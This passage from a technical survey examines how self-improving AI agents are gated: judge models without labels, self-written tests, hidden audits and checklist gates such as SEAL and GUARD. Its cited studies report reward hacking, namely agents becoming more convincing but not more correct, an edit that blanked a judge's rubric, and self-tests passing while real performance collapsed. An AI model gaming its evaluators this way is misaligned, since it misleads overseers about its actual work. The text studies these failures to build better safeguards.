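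| Round | Skills, all accepted | Tasks solved | Skills, with a gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without a gate, performance rose for three rounds and then lost most of its gain. Shang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to skills that are harmful on their own and partly to skills that are harmless alone but give conflicting advice together. They also note that the model sees the existing pool when it writes each new batch. A mistaken skill can therefore shape later skills, which repeat the mistake with no record of its source.

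For example, in round 3 the model wrote a skill about resolving conflicts in the version-control program git, and in round 4 that skill led to two more, about merging and rebasing. When the researchers deleted the original, those two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build up skills over time, similarly reports that incorrect early skills can keep lowering performance on later tasks.

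Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the whole pool, after performance had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. Deleting the eight skills they had identified as sources of harm recovered 1.7 points, and deleting their descendants as well recovered 6.7. The second repair required a record of which skills had influenced which others, which ordinary skill libraries don't keep.

The researchers call the contamination irreversible, but that is true only if the retailer tries to undo it by deleting individual skills. If the retailer had saved the complete pool from round 3, it could restore that pool and remove every later error at once. It would be hard to know that round 3 was the right one to restore, though, and the researchers knew only because they had scored every round against labels.

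Inheritance may not explain the entire fall. An agent with 179 skills in its context could also do worse because it has more text to search through, and the experiment did not compare pools of equal size. The 95% intervals are also wide, at about 30 points. Shang and colleagues argue that the opposite trends of the two agents could not arise by chance. That seems too confident, since they report only one sequence of rounds for each method, and every round builds on the pool from the one before. The ungated pool was still useful on InterCode NL2Bash, a set of 200 shorter command-line tasks. The agent solved 65.5% of them with that pool, 57.5% with the hand-written skills and 69.0% with the gated pool.

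The gated agent added a skill to its context only after the skill passed four checks. A program first checked the skill's format. The system then ran the agent with and without the skill on 14 held-out tasks and rejected the skill if the success rate fell. A language model reviewed the skill's text for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Finally, the system assembled the active pool one skill at a time, keeping a skill only if it raised the pool's joint score on the same 14 tasks.

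The automatic checker graded those 14 tasks, so they served as a labelled audit set. The parts of the gate that used these labels appear to have mattered most. Removing the test of individual skills lowered the final score by 10 points, and removing the joint selection lowered it by 8. Removing the language model's review lowered it by 4, and removing the format check lowered it by 2, or one task out of 50. Each trial kept at least one labelled test, so none measured how well the format check and the language model's review would have protected the agent without any labelled test.

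## Can a language model judge updates without the answers?

The closest replacement for a labelled gate is a language model judge. Each night, it could score the test conversations from both versions of the agent without seeing the correct outcomes, and the retailer would accept the candidate if its conversations scored higher.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, start from the pessimistic assumption that a language model judge without the answer has to solve the task again and check whether the agent reached the same result. The judge's ability to grade would then be limited by its ability to solve the task.

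### Grading by solving

Suppose a task has k possible answers and only one is right. The judge works out its own answer and is right with probability c, which Chen and colleagues call its competence. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong answers. It approves the agent's answer if the two match.

The judge passes a right answer only if it also reached that answer, so the true-positive rate is T = c. It passes a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. The judge errs with probability 1 − c, and its errors are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, so the false-positive rate is F = (1 − c)/(k − 1).

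The AUC, or area under the curve, turns these two rates into one measure. Take a right answer and a wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores the right one higher, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for a coin toss. A judge that can only approve or reject ranks the pair correctly with probability T(1 − F), and gives both answers the same verdict with probability TF + (1 − T)(1 − F). Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

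AUC = ½(1 + T − F),

and substituting the two rates gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

If a judge solves 62.6% of four-option questions, T is 0.626 and F is 0.374/3, or about 0.125, so the AUC is 0.751. When answers are free text, k is very large and two independent mistakes almost never match, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2.

Blind guessing among k answers succeeds with probability 1/k. When a judge's competence c equals 1/k, ck − 1 is zero and its verdicts carry no information. A judge is therefore useful to a gate only if c is above 1/k.

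### Shared mistakes

Clearing that floor is not enough, because the judge and the agent may make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the probability that the judge's own answer matches the agent's answer when the agent is wrong. Then

AUC = ½(1 + c − ρ).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0.125, as calculated above. If the judge shared 40% of the agent's errors, the AUC would fall from 0.751 to 0.613. If it shared 62.6% of them, the AUC would be 0.5, even though the judge still solved most of the questions. At the support desk, the agent and the judge might both be unaware of an unwritten rule that the warehouse can't recall a parcel once it is packed. The agent would then promise the cancellation, and the judge would approve the promise.

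Language models share mistakes, which can bias their judgments of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used accurate models as judges and found that each overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it couldn't credit a right answer to a question it got wrong. This understatement could hold back a self-improving agent, because when an edit lets the agent solve a task the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the agent's correct answer as a mistake.

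Other evidence links grading to solving. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges graded other models' answers more accurately on questions they had answered correctly themselves. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in false reference answers that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge, and the judges often failed to follow them. This situation is unusual, but the result suggests that a judge may fall back on its own solution even when given another.

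### Measuring a judge without letting it decide

Chen and colleagues tested their formula on real improvement runs. They ran SkillOpt with its usual labelled gate and also had a judge score every answer, but the judge's scores did not affect which edits passed. They then used the labels to identify the correct answers and calculated the AUC of the judge's scores. The agent's model was Claude Haiku, and the main judge was Claude Sonnet.

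Pooling the answers to different questions can make a judge look better than it is, because easy questions get more right answers and a judge could score well just by recognising them, without reading the answers. That skill is useless to a gate, which runs both versions on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. On factual questions, Sonnet's AUC was 0.855 when answers were pooled and 0.735 within questions. On research mathematics, its within-question AUC was 0.489, slightly below chance.

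The table lists these results beside the values the formula predicts from the judge's competence. The predicted values are upper limits, because noise and shared mistakes can only lower the AUC. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent answered each one only once, so there were no within-question pairs to compare.

| Task | Judge | k | Competence c | Upper limit | Measured AUC | Comparison |
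|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 | Within question |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | Free text | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 | Within question |
| Factual questions | Haiku | Free text | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 | Within question |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 | Pooled |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 | Pooled |

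The limit holds in all three within-question comparisons. Haiku exceeded it in the pooled measurement on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps because pooling inflated the result or because Haiku grades better than it solves when it can read the agent's reasoning. The data can't separate the two explanations.

Smaller judges can beat guessing on the questions themselves and still judge no better than chance. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, DeepSeek-8B solved 37% of the questions and MiMo-7B solved 42%, but their AUCs were 0.48 and 0.47, where chance is 0.5. These AUCs are pooled, which usually favours the judge.

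It is also easy to overestimate c. Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the GPQA-Diamond questions that it finished within its token budget, but only 62.6% when unfinished questions counted as wrong. It solved 54.7% of a similar benchmark that is newer and so less likely to have appeared in its training data. Using these three figures as c in the formula gives limits of 0.893, 0.751 and 0.698. A retailer that relied on its judge's published accuracy would greatly overestimate how well the gate could work.

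### Letting the judge decide

A judge that grades well when its scores don't affect the agent may behave differently when they decide which edits are kept. Chen and colleagues tested this in a small experiment that changed only the gate, which accepts or rejects edits. A judge passed their screen if the confidence interval for its within-question AUC lay above 0.5. The final score is the finished skill's result on held-out labelled tasks.

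| Task | Gate | Within-question AUC | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Labels | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.908 |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.825 |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.842 |
| Factual questions | Random | – | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Labels | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.363 |
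| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

In mathematics, the judge did clearly worse than random acceptance. Its two runs ended at 0.225 and 0.250, while the two random runs ended at 0.325 and 0.375. The judge's AUC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones, so using it to select updates was counterproductive.

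Chen and colleagues emphasise that the judge that passed the screen accepted no harmful edits. That is useful for a live agent, but a gate that rejected every edit would do the same. On factual questions, this judge had the lowest average score of the four gates, below random acceptance and the judge that failed the screen. The experiment had only three runs per gate on factual questions and two in mathematics, and the ranges for the passing judge and the random gate overlap. The results therefore can't establish that the judge was worse than random acceptance, but they provide no evidence that passing the screen makes a judge worth using.

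The screen also needs labels. Measuring the AUC requires knowing which answers were right, and measuring c requires gold answers to the tasks that the judge attempts. For the support desk, these labelled examples are a calibration set. The set can rule out a hopeless judge before the first night, but it measures the judge on edits that a labelled gate accepted. Edits that the judge itself selects may be harder for it to grade.

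### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

A gate compares two versions, so one might hope that the judge's errors would cancel. They do so only in part. Let p be the share of conversations that a version handles correctly, and q the share that the judge approves. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the judge approves a fraction T of the good conversations and a fraction F of the bad ones, so

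q = pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F).

If T and F are the same for the incumbent (version 0) and the candidate (version 1), subtracting gives

q₁ − q₀ = (T − F)(p₁ − p₀).

The difference the judge measures is the true difference multiplied by T − F. For the four-option judge above, this factor is about 0.5, so a real gain of 10 points looks like a gain of about 5. The direction is still right as long as T exceeds F, so a gate that accepts any positive difference would choose correctly given enough test conversations. It would need roughly four times as many conversations as a labelled gate, because the sample size needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct for this shrinkage by estimating T and F on a labelled calibration set.

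The problem is more serious when the edit changes T or F, the rates at which the judge approves correct and incorrect conversations. Suppose T is 0.626 and both versions handle 60% of conversations correctly, but the candidate's bad conversations are more convincing and raise F from 0.125 to 0.20. The judge approves 42.6% of the incumbent's conversations and 45.6% of the candidate's, a gain of 3 points (0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03) even though the candidate is no better. The same rise in F can also hide a real loss, since the candidate could handle 7 points fewer conversations correctly and still match the incumbent's approval rate.

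A judge's score can also fall when true quality rises. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example with a much better judge than this one, with T at 0.90 and F at 0.05. The new version raises true quality by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge recognises its good outputs slightly less often, so T drops to 0.87. As a result, the judge's score falls by 0.25 points. Schultzberg notes that testing on more tasks only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Correcting it takes human labels on outputs from both versions, so an improvement loop would need labelled outputs from every candidate.

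### Adaptation to the judge

An improvement loop makes such distortions more likely. The gate keeps edits that raise q, and an edit can do that by improving the agent's work or by making its failures look better. For example, the proposer might add a line telling the support agent to end every chat with a confident summary of what it has done. After a wrong cancellation, the summary makes the conversation read like a success. The gate will tend to keep such a line even if the proposer produces one only now and then, with no intent to deceive.

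*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a model trained on a judge's verdicts can win more approval without becoming more accurate. Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed. Over training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Those figures imply that the judge approved at least 65% of wrong answers at the start and at least 92% at the end. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the agent's error rate, which was 80% for Zhou's models. For an agent that is already right 95% of the time, the gap could be at most 5 percentage points.

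A better judge seems to be exploited less. Across 12 pairings of a judge with a trained model, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges with a higher AUC were exploited less by the end of training (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The AUC measured before training did not clearly predict when the exploitation would begin.

What a model learns from a judge's error depends on the kind of error. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but almost none of the effect carried over to new questions. Preferences about style did carry over, and training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

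A judge's rejections had the widest effect when they covered a whole category of question. In one set of runs, a strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem. Similarly, if a retailer's judge tended to reject goodwill refunds, its agent might stop offering them while the average score still looked good.

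These three studies changed the model's weights. A nightly edit to a page of instructions may put less pressure on the scorer, but a loop that edits only text can still exploit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One edit replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose that the software couldn't read, so the software always filled in a rating of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was near the average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the edit. The weak point was the surrounding software, and this loop had labels. Wahi's account is a field report on small test suites, but it supports his point that an optimiser finds and exploits the errors in its score rather than averaging them out.

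### Adding more judges

A panel of judges would help if their mistakes were independent. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, which made the panel worth only about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 and a worth of 2.2 judges. Both results agree with a standard formula for correlated measurements,

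effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. As n grows, this approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a panel of a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than nine independent judgments would be. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers, and Yue and Vance's judges from four laboratories shared most of their false rejections. When Yue and Vance replaced their single strict judge with a majority vote of five, their two trained models still lost 85% and 95% of their correct answers on former-state capitals.

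A panel also offers limited protection against answers that adapt to a judge. Even when Zhou required three judges from different model families to approve each answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers that had evolved to pass one judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the judges share, which again requires labels before the loop starts.

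### Asking which version is better

A judge may do better if it compares two versions directly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating single responses gave different scores on different runs and bunched their ratings near the top of the scale. A comparison doesn't need a stable scale. However, the formula for q also applies to preferences, so a judge that consistently favors one version's style would still bias the result.

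Experiments from July 2026 added such a pairwise validator to GEPA, which evolves prompts, and to ADRS and ShinkaEvolve, which evolve programs. The validator is a fixed language model that compares the outputs of a parent and its child and picks the better one. In GEPA, it compares them on three tasks, and the majority result decides.

The experiments included two main designs for GEPA. In Adaptive Focus, the validator accepts or rejects each edited prompt, while GEPA still uses labelled validation scores to choose the parent, which is the prompt to edit next. Soft Elo doesn't use those scores to choose the parent. It gives every prompt a chess-style rating and updates it after comparing the prompt with its parent and three earlier prompts. The table shows test scores for an agent based on Qwen3-8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma-4 as the validator.

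| Benchmark | GEPA with labels | Haiku, labelled parent selection | Haiku, ratings | Gemma, labelled parent selection | Gemma, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 77.0 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 60.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 78.3 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| PUPA (removing personal details) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

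Each design beat the labelled baseline in five of its eight comparisons. The test sets had only 30 or 50 tasks, so many of the differences could be chance. But a judge that couldn't tell good prompts from bad would be unlikely to produce the gains seen on IFBench with both validators. The baseline may have been easy to beat, because its validation pool held at most 30 tasks and GEPA could have overfitted its prompts to them.

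The researchers single out PUPA with the Gemma validator as the failing case, where none of the six designs they tried reached the baseline. They suggest that the validator struggled with the task itself, as expected under the solver model. The score fell further on HotpotQA when parent selection didn't use labels, dropping by about 17 points with either validator. The same design also did badly with Qwen3-8B as its own validator, scoring between 57.6 and 68.4 in three runs. For the Qwen agent, the comparisons evidently couldn't fully replace the labelled scores, although an agent based on gpt-oss-20b rose from 86.9 to 89.1 on HotpotQA under the ratings design.

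Even the ratings design isn't reference-free in the sense that matters to the retailer. The validator runs after GEPA's usual batch test, which filters candidates by comparing labelled scores, and the results are for the final prompt, chosen by its score on labelled validation tasks. Another design, which showed the validator a few labelled examples, had the best score in 8 of 20 comparisons, more than any other design.

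For the systems that evolve programs, the baseline runs each program and measures its result. One task is to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Without any measured scores, the pairwise gate beat this baseline in four of ten comparisons, and its worst loss was 14%, on scheduling database transactions. When the system kept the measured scores for choosing parents, the pairwise gate won six comparisons and tied one. The validator seems to work better as an addition to trusted scores than as a replacement for them. Comparing pairs gave higher results than rating programs one at a time in eight of the ten cases.

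### When checking is easier than solving

The solver model is too pessimistic for some tasks. Chen and colleagues limit it to questions with a single right answer that the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. Checking can be much easier than solving when a simple test exposes the mistake, such as a wrong unit. A judge that can't prove a theorem may still detect an invalid step in a proof of it.

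A judge can check much of the support desk's work against the log and the policy. To see whether the agent confirmed an order before cancelling it, the judge only has to check which event came first in the log. To check a refund, it can compare the purchase date with the policy's deadline. Working through a checklist of such points is easier for the judge than reaching a verdict on the whole conversation. It is harder to judge whether the customer would have been happier with a replacement, because the judge has to work that out much as the agent did.

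Seeing the agent's work can also help a judge solve a problem it couldn't have solved alone, which may be why Haiku exceeded its limit on GPQA-Diamond. But the formula assumes that the judge reaches its own answer independently, and a judge that reads a fluent wrong solution first may follow it. Zhou's judge approved most of the wrong answers it saw even before training had made them more persuasive. The judge is most reliable where the evidence comes from somewhere other than the agent's account, such as the order database. Wahi's system goes further and lets fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge, so an edit that fails a check is rejected however persuasive its text is.

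## Can the agent write its own tests?

Wahi's mechanical checks can overrule a judge, but someone has to write them. A loop that changes the agent's instructions every night would need new checks almost as often, which is more human work than the retailer wants. The agent could write the checks itself, adding a test conversation and a condition for passing with each new rule, much as a programmer adds a unit test for a new function. The same model would then control both the agent's behaviour and the standard for judging it.

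### Rewriting a policy and its tests together

Guo and colleagues, who derived the limit on a gate's two error rates, tested this arrangement on five Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. Seven language models wrote programs to play them. Each model kept one file for the playing policy and another for tests of that policy, starting with a weak policy and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, it read both files and the latest test results, then submitted new versions of both files. The tests gave the policy a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests passed. The basic version of the experiment had no gate, so every submission replaced the previous one.

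The researchers then measured how well the final policies played by averaging the game score over five hidden random seeds, with six full episodes for each. They never showed the models the result. The hidden games also behaved slightly differently from the ones the models knew. For example, the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action.

All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the policy played worse than random button presses. Six of these were in Pong, where losing every point gives −21.0 and random play averages −20.7, so those policies had learned nothing useful but were only slightly worse than random. The other nine can't be explained this way. Qwen3.6-Plus finished below random play in all five games and scored zero in three, though its self-scores never fell below 0.92. GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score in every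 game. Its Ms. Pac-Man policy was much better than random, but its Seaquest policy scored zero.

Some of this gap may come from the changed conditions. A model could have written fair tests of the game it knew and still failed when the game began repeating actions. The hidden scores reflect both this problem and tests that were too easy. The retailer would face both problems too, since next week's customers won't behave exactly like the ones in its test conversations.

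Guo and colleagues distinguish policies that never became good from those that became good and then got worse. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%. The support agent could similarly lose a working cancellation rule from its instructions if it replaced the old test conversations along with the rule.

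### Making the agent's tests stricter

Guo and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, the model could strengthen its tests but not weaken them. In the second, a candidate had to beat a trivial baseline. The third was a gate that used the self-written tests and, when it rejected a candidate, kept the accepted policy and its tests together. The table shows hidden Breakout scores after ten rounds, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. The last two columns are for a fourth remedy, a hidden audit.

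| Model | No protection | Tests only strengthened | Must beat trivial baseline | Gate on self-tests | Hidden audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
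| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The first two remedies each did worse than no protection for four of the six models. Neither rule compares the candidate with the incumbent on anything that matters, so a model can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong situations, or lose half of its policy's skill and still beat a trivial baseline.

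### A hidden audit with a one-bit answer

The researchers' own remedy, SEAL, makes that comparison. The model keeps writing tests and may use them for debugging, but they no longer decide what gets deployed. Instead, the system runs both policies on a fixed set of hidden games. If b is the incumbent's average score and c the candidate's, the gate accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

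The subtracted term is a tolerance, set to the larger of a fixed amount and a fraction of the incumbent's score. The only feedback the model receives is whether the gate accepted its candidate. After a rejection, the system keeps the old policy and tests. The gate can accept a candidate that scores slightly below the incumbent, so small losses could add up over successive updates. Zhang and colleagues point out this weakness in gates that tolerate a fixed loss from the incumbent.

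This audit runs the real game and reads the real score, so it puts ground truth inside the gate. That makes it an audit set, and a loop that relies on it is not reference-free. Atari games also produce their scores automatically, whereas the retailer would have to pay its experienced employee to produce hidden conversations with recorded correct outcomes.

All six models finished higher on Breakout with the audit than without it, and Gemini's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. In twelve comparisons on three other games, the audit helped in nine, made no difference in two and hurt in one. The two ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at −21 with or without the audit, presumably because neither model proposed a good policy for it to keep.

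The table overstates the audit's contribution because the conditions received different numbers of proposals. Guo and colleagues ran a smaller Breakout comparison with four models and equal numbers of proposals. Final scores averaged 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the gate on self-written tests and 15.4 with the audit. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but the agent with no gate then lost 6.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to reject changes and keep what already worked. For DeepSeek, the self-written tests did slightly better than the audit, 16.4 against 16.2.

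Guo and colleagues conclude that some outside check is necessary when the agent writes its own tests. Their equal-proposals comparison supports a weaker claim, since the self-written tests produced about four-fifths of the audit's gain. But in the larger experiment, a gate using self-written tests did better than no protection for only two of five models. A retailer could reasonably try such a gate but couldn't rely on it.

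Showing the models their audit scores after a rejection removed some of the benefit. Five of the six did worse than when they got only a yes or no, and one did the same. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, although the best and worst of its three yes-or-no runs were about 52 points apart. Repeated feedback can leak the content of a hidden test, and scores leak more of it than yes-or-no answers do.

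The audit also made mistakes. In one longer run, it accepted two candidates and rejected nineteen. The second accepted candidate raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the score in the separate deployment test fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

### A checklist written before the attempt

GUARD, Zhang and colleagues' system, uses no trusted score in its loop. Instead, it writes the tests before the agent takes its first action on a task. A language model reads the task, the descriptions of the available tools and the structure of the data, then writes a checklist of four to eight yes-or-no requirements without seeing any attempt at the task. The system stores the checklist and uses it for every version of the agent, so a candidate can't change the standard it has to meet.

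For a customer who wants to cancel an order, the checklist might be:

- the agent identified the order by its number
- the agent waited for the customer's confirmation before cancelling
- the database shows one cancellation, for that order
- the final reply explains what will happen to the payment

GUARD checks the requirements in two layers. Ordinary code checks what it can in a sandbox, a disposable copy of the environment, such as whether the tool calls ran without errors, whether the order number exists and whether the agent canceled twice. A language model then grades the remaining requirements one at a time, using the request, the trace and the final reply. A task's score is the percentage of requirements met. The design relies on each requirement being easier to check than to satisfy.

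GUARD also uses the checklists to classify failures for the proposer. It compares the last two accepted versions on each requirement. With one run per version, a requirement gets priority 2 if the newer version broke it, 1 if neither version met it, and 0 if the newer version meets it. GUARD instructs the proposer to keep the rules that support requirements the newer version meets. If a rule caused a newly broken requirement, the proposer should narrow it with a condition rather than delete it. For example, a confirmation rule that stalls simple refunds might become "only if the customer asks to cancel an order, read the order back first".

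The proposer writes at least two candidates, and the system normally runs all of them on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues show one round on four tasks about personnel records. The incumbent averaged 75 points. One candidate tied each rule to a particular tool call or phrase and averaged 93.75, improving one task and harming none. The other used broad triggers and told the agent to carry out any pending database change before every final reply. It averaged 68.75, improving one task and harming three. Both candidates came from identical prompts, so they differed only because of random sampling by the model.

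### Weighing gains against harm

The better candidate must still pass GUARD's gate, which requires the net gain to be greater than the harm. The net gain is the average change in score over all tasks. The harm is the sum of the losses alone, divided by the same number of tasks.

Suppose the retailer tests a new instruction on ten tasks.

| Changes in score | Net gain | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
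| +20 on three tasks, −15 on one | (60 − 15)/10 = 4.5 | 15/10 = 1.5 | Accept |
| +20 on two tasks, −25 on one | (40 − 25)/10 = 1.5 | 25/10 = 2.5 | Reject |

A greedy gate would accept both edits because each raises the average. GUARD requires the net gain, which already subtracts the losses, to be larger than the losses, so total gains must be more than twice total losses. It therefore accepts the first edit, which gains 60 points and needs more than 30, and rejects the second, which gains 40 and needs more than 50.

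The experiments add a noise floor to this rule, so a loss counts as harm only if a task drops by more than 15 points. The loss in the first case would not count, and the edit would still pass. The floor stops one unreliable verdict from blocking a good edit, but it treats long and short checklists differently, because one requirement is worth 25 points on a list of four and 12.5 on a list of eight. An edit could break one of eight requirements on each of five tasks and gain 25 points on three others. Its net gain would be 1.25 and its harm zero, so it would pass, although it would fail by a wide margin without the floor.

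In most of the experiments, GUARD also limits how many tasks an edit may harm, often to one or none. If an edit is rejected only because of a few isolated losses, the proposer gets one chance to add a narrower condition. The system then reruns the repaired candidate and applies the gate again. It keeps a record of rejected edits so that the proposer doesn't repeat them.

### How GUARD performed

Zhang and colleagues compared GUARD with methods that save memories and skills, with GEPA, and with two systems that rewrite the harness, RRSI and Meta-Harness. RRSI diagnoses failures before rewriting, and Meta-Harness uses past traces to search for better versions. No method had access to labels while it adapted, so GEPA ran without the labelled scores it normally uses, and RRSI accepted every rewrite because its usual gate needs a validation set. The comparison shows how GUARD ranks among loops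 without labels, but not how close it comes to a loop with a labelled gate.

| Method | Calendar tools, accuracy | Changing task streams, final accuracy | Drops in accuracy, out of 12 stages | Memory across sessions, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 71.9% | 69.9% | 0 | 37.2% |
| Saved memories and skills | 68.0% | 70.3% | 5 | 85.2% |
| RRSI | 74.3% | 67.9% | 8 | 80.9% |
| GEPA | 70.7% | 72.4% | 3 | 85.8% |
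| Meta-Harness | 74.5% | 71.2% | 4 | 81.2% |
| GUARD | 80.8% | 73.2% | 0 | 85.4% |

GUARD's 80.8% on the calendar tools is the score of the best of its five configurations. The entire gain came from one set of instructions, which GUARD accepted at the first of three stages before rejecting everything else. These instructions also cut the agent's token use per task from about 131,000 to 60,000. With 43 test tasks, the improvement over the unedited agent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but the lead over Meta-Harness could be (p = 0.11).

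The task streams test whether an agent keeps old skills when the work changes without notice, for example from calling tools to querying databases. GUARD was the only adapting method whose average accuracy never dropped from one stage to the next. Its lead over GEPA in final accuracy was small, about three tasks in 360. GUARD also had the advantage of filing its rules by the tools a task offers and showing the agent only the matching section. With a single shared file like GEPA's, its final accuracy was 72.35%, compared with 72.40% for GEPA, but it still did not lose accuracy on tasks it had already learned. GUARD's protection of old skills therefore seems to be a stronger result than its higher final score.

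The memory benchmark is weaker evidence for the gate. Rerunning long histories would have been awkward, so a critic model read the accumulated sessions and scored the incumbent and both candidates in one pass, using four general criteria instead of the task checklists. It admitted all 24 winners, so any benefit must have come from the proposals and the choice between candidates, not from the gate. GUARD scored well above GEPA at replacing outdated information (92.4% against 77.7%), but the critic's criteria included exactly that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria overlap with what the benchmark measures, while the competing methods kept their own prompts.

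The main results on this benchmark also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review the work and write the edits for an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the agent may have benefited from the stronger model's knowledge. This does not explain the results on the other two benchmarks in the table, where Gemini 4 filled every role. In a repeat of the memory benchmark with Opus in every role, GUARD scored 87.0% and its closest competitor 86.6%.

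### What the gate protects

An ablation shows the gate's contribution most clearly. It covered 236 test tasks across five kinds of office software and again used the stronger reviewer.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited agent | 65.8% |
| Full GUARD | 66.5% |
| Without the comparison of broken and unmet requirements | 59.1% |
| Without the gate | 56.1% |

The loop made the agent almost ten points worse without GUARD's gate and less than one point better with it. In this setting the gate helped mainly by rejecting bad edits, and a retailer that already had a decent agent might have done nearly as well by leaving it alone. In a separate test on service-desk tasks, running two candidates side by side reached 81.1%, compared with 78.9% for trying the same number one after another.

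Zhang and colleagues also checked the accepted edits against hidden labels afterwards. In the experiments where the system ran every candidate, all 19 accepted versions did at least as well as the original agent on the relevant test tasks, and 15 did better. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out false accepts, because an edit could make the current version worse and still leave it better than the original. The results also leave out the rejected candidates, so they can't be used to calculate a false-reject rate.

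The paper's theorem has a similar limit. It guarantees that the self-review score can't fall on a fixed set of gated tasks. This follows almost directly from the rule, because every accepted edit has a positive net gain and a rejected edit changes nothing. But that score is based on the checklist, so true performance can still fall if the checklist leaves something out. The guarantee also doesn't carry over when the set of tasks changes.

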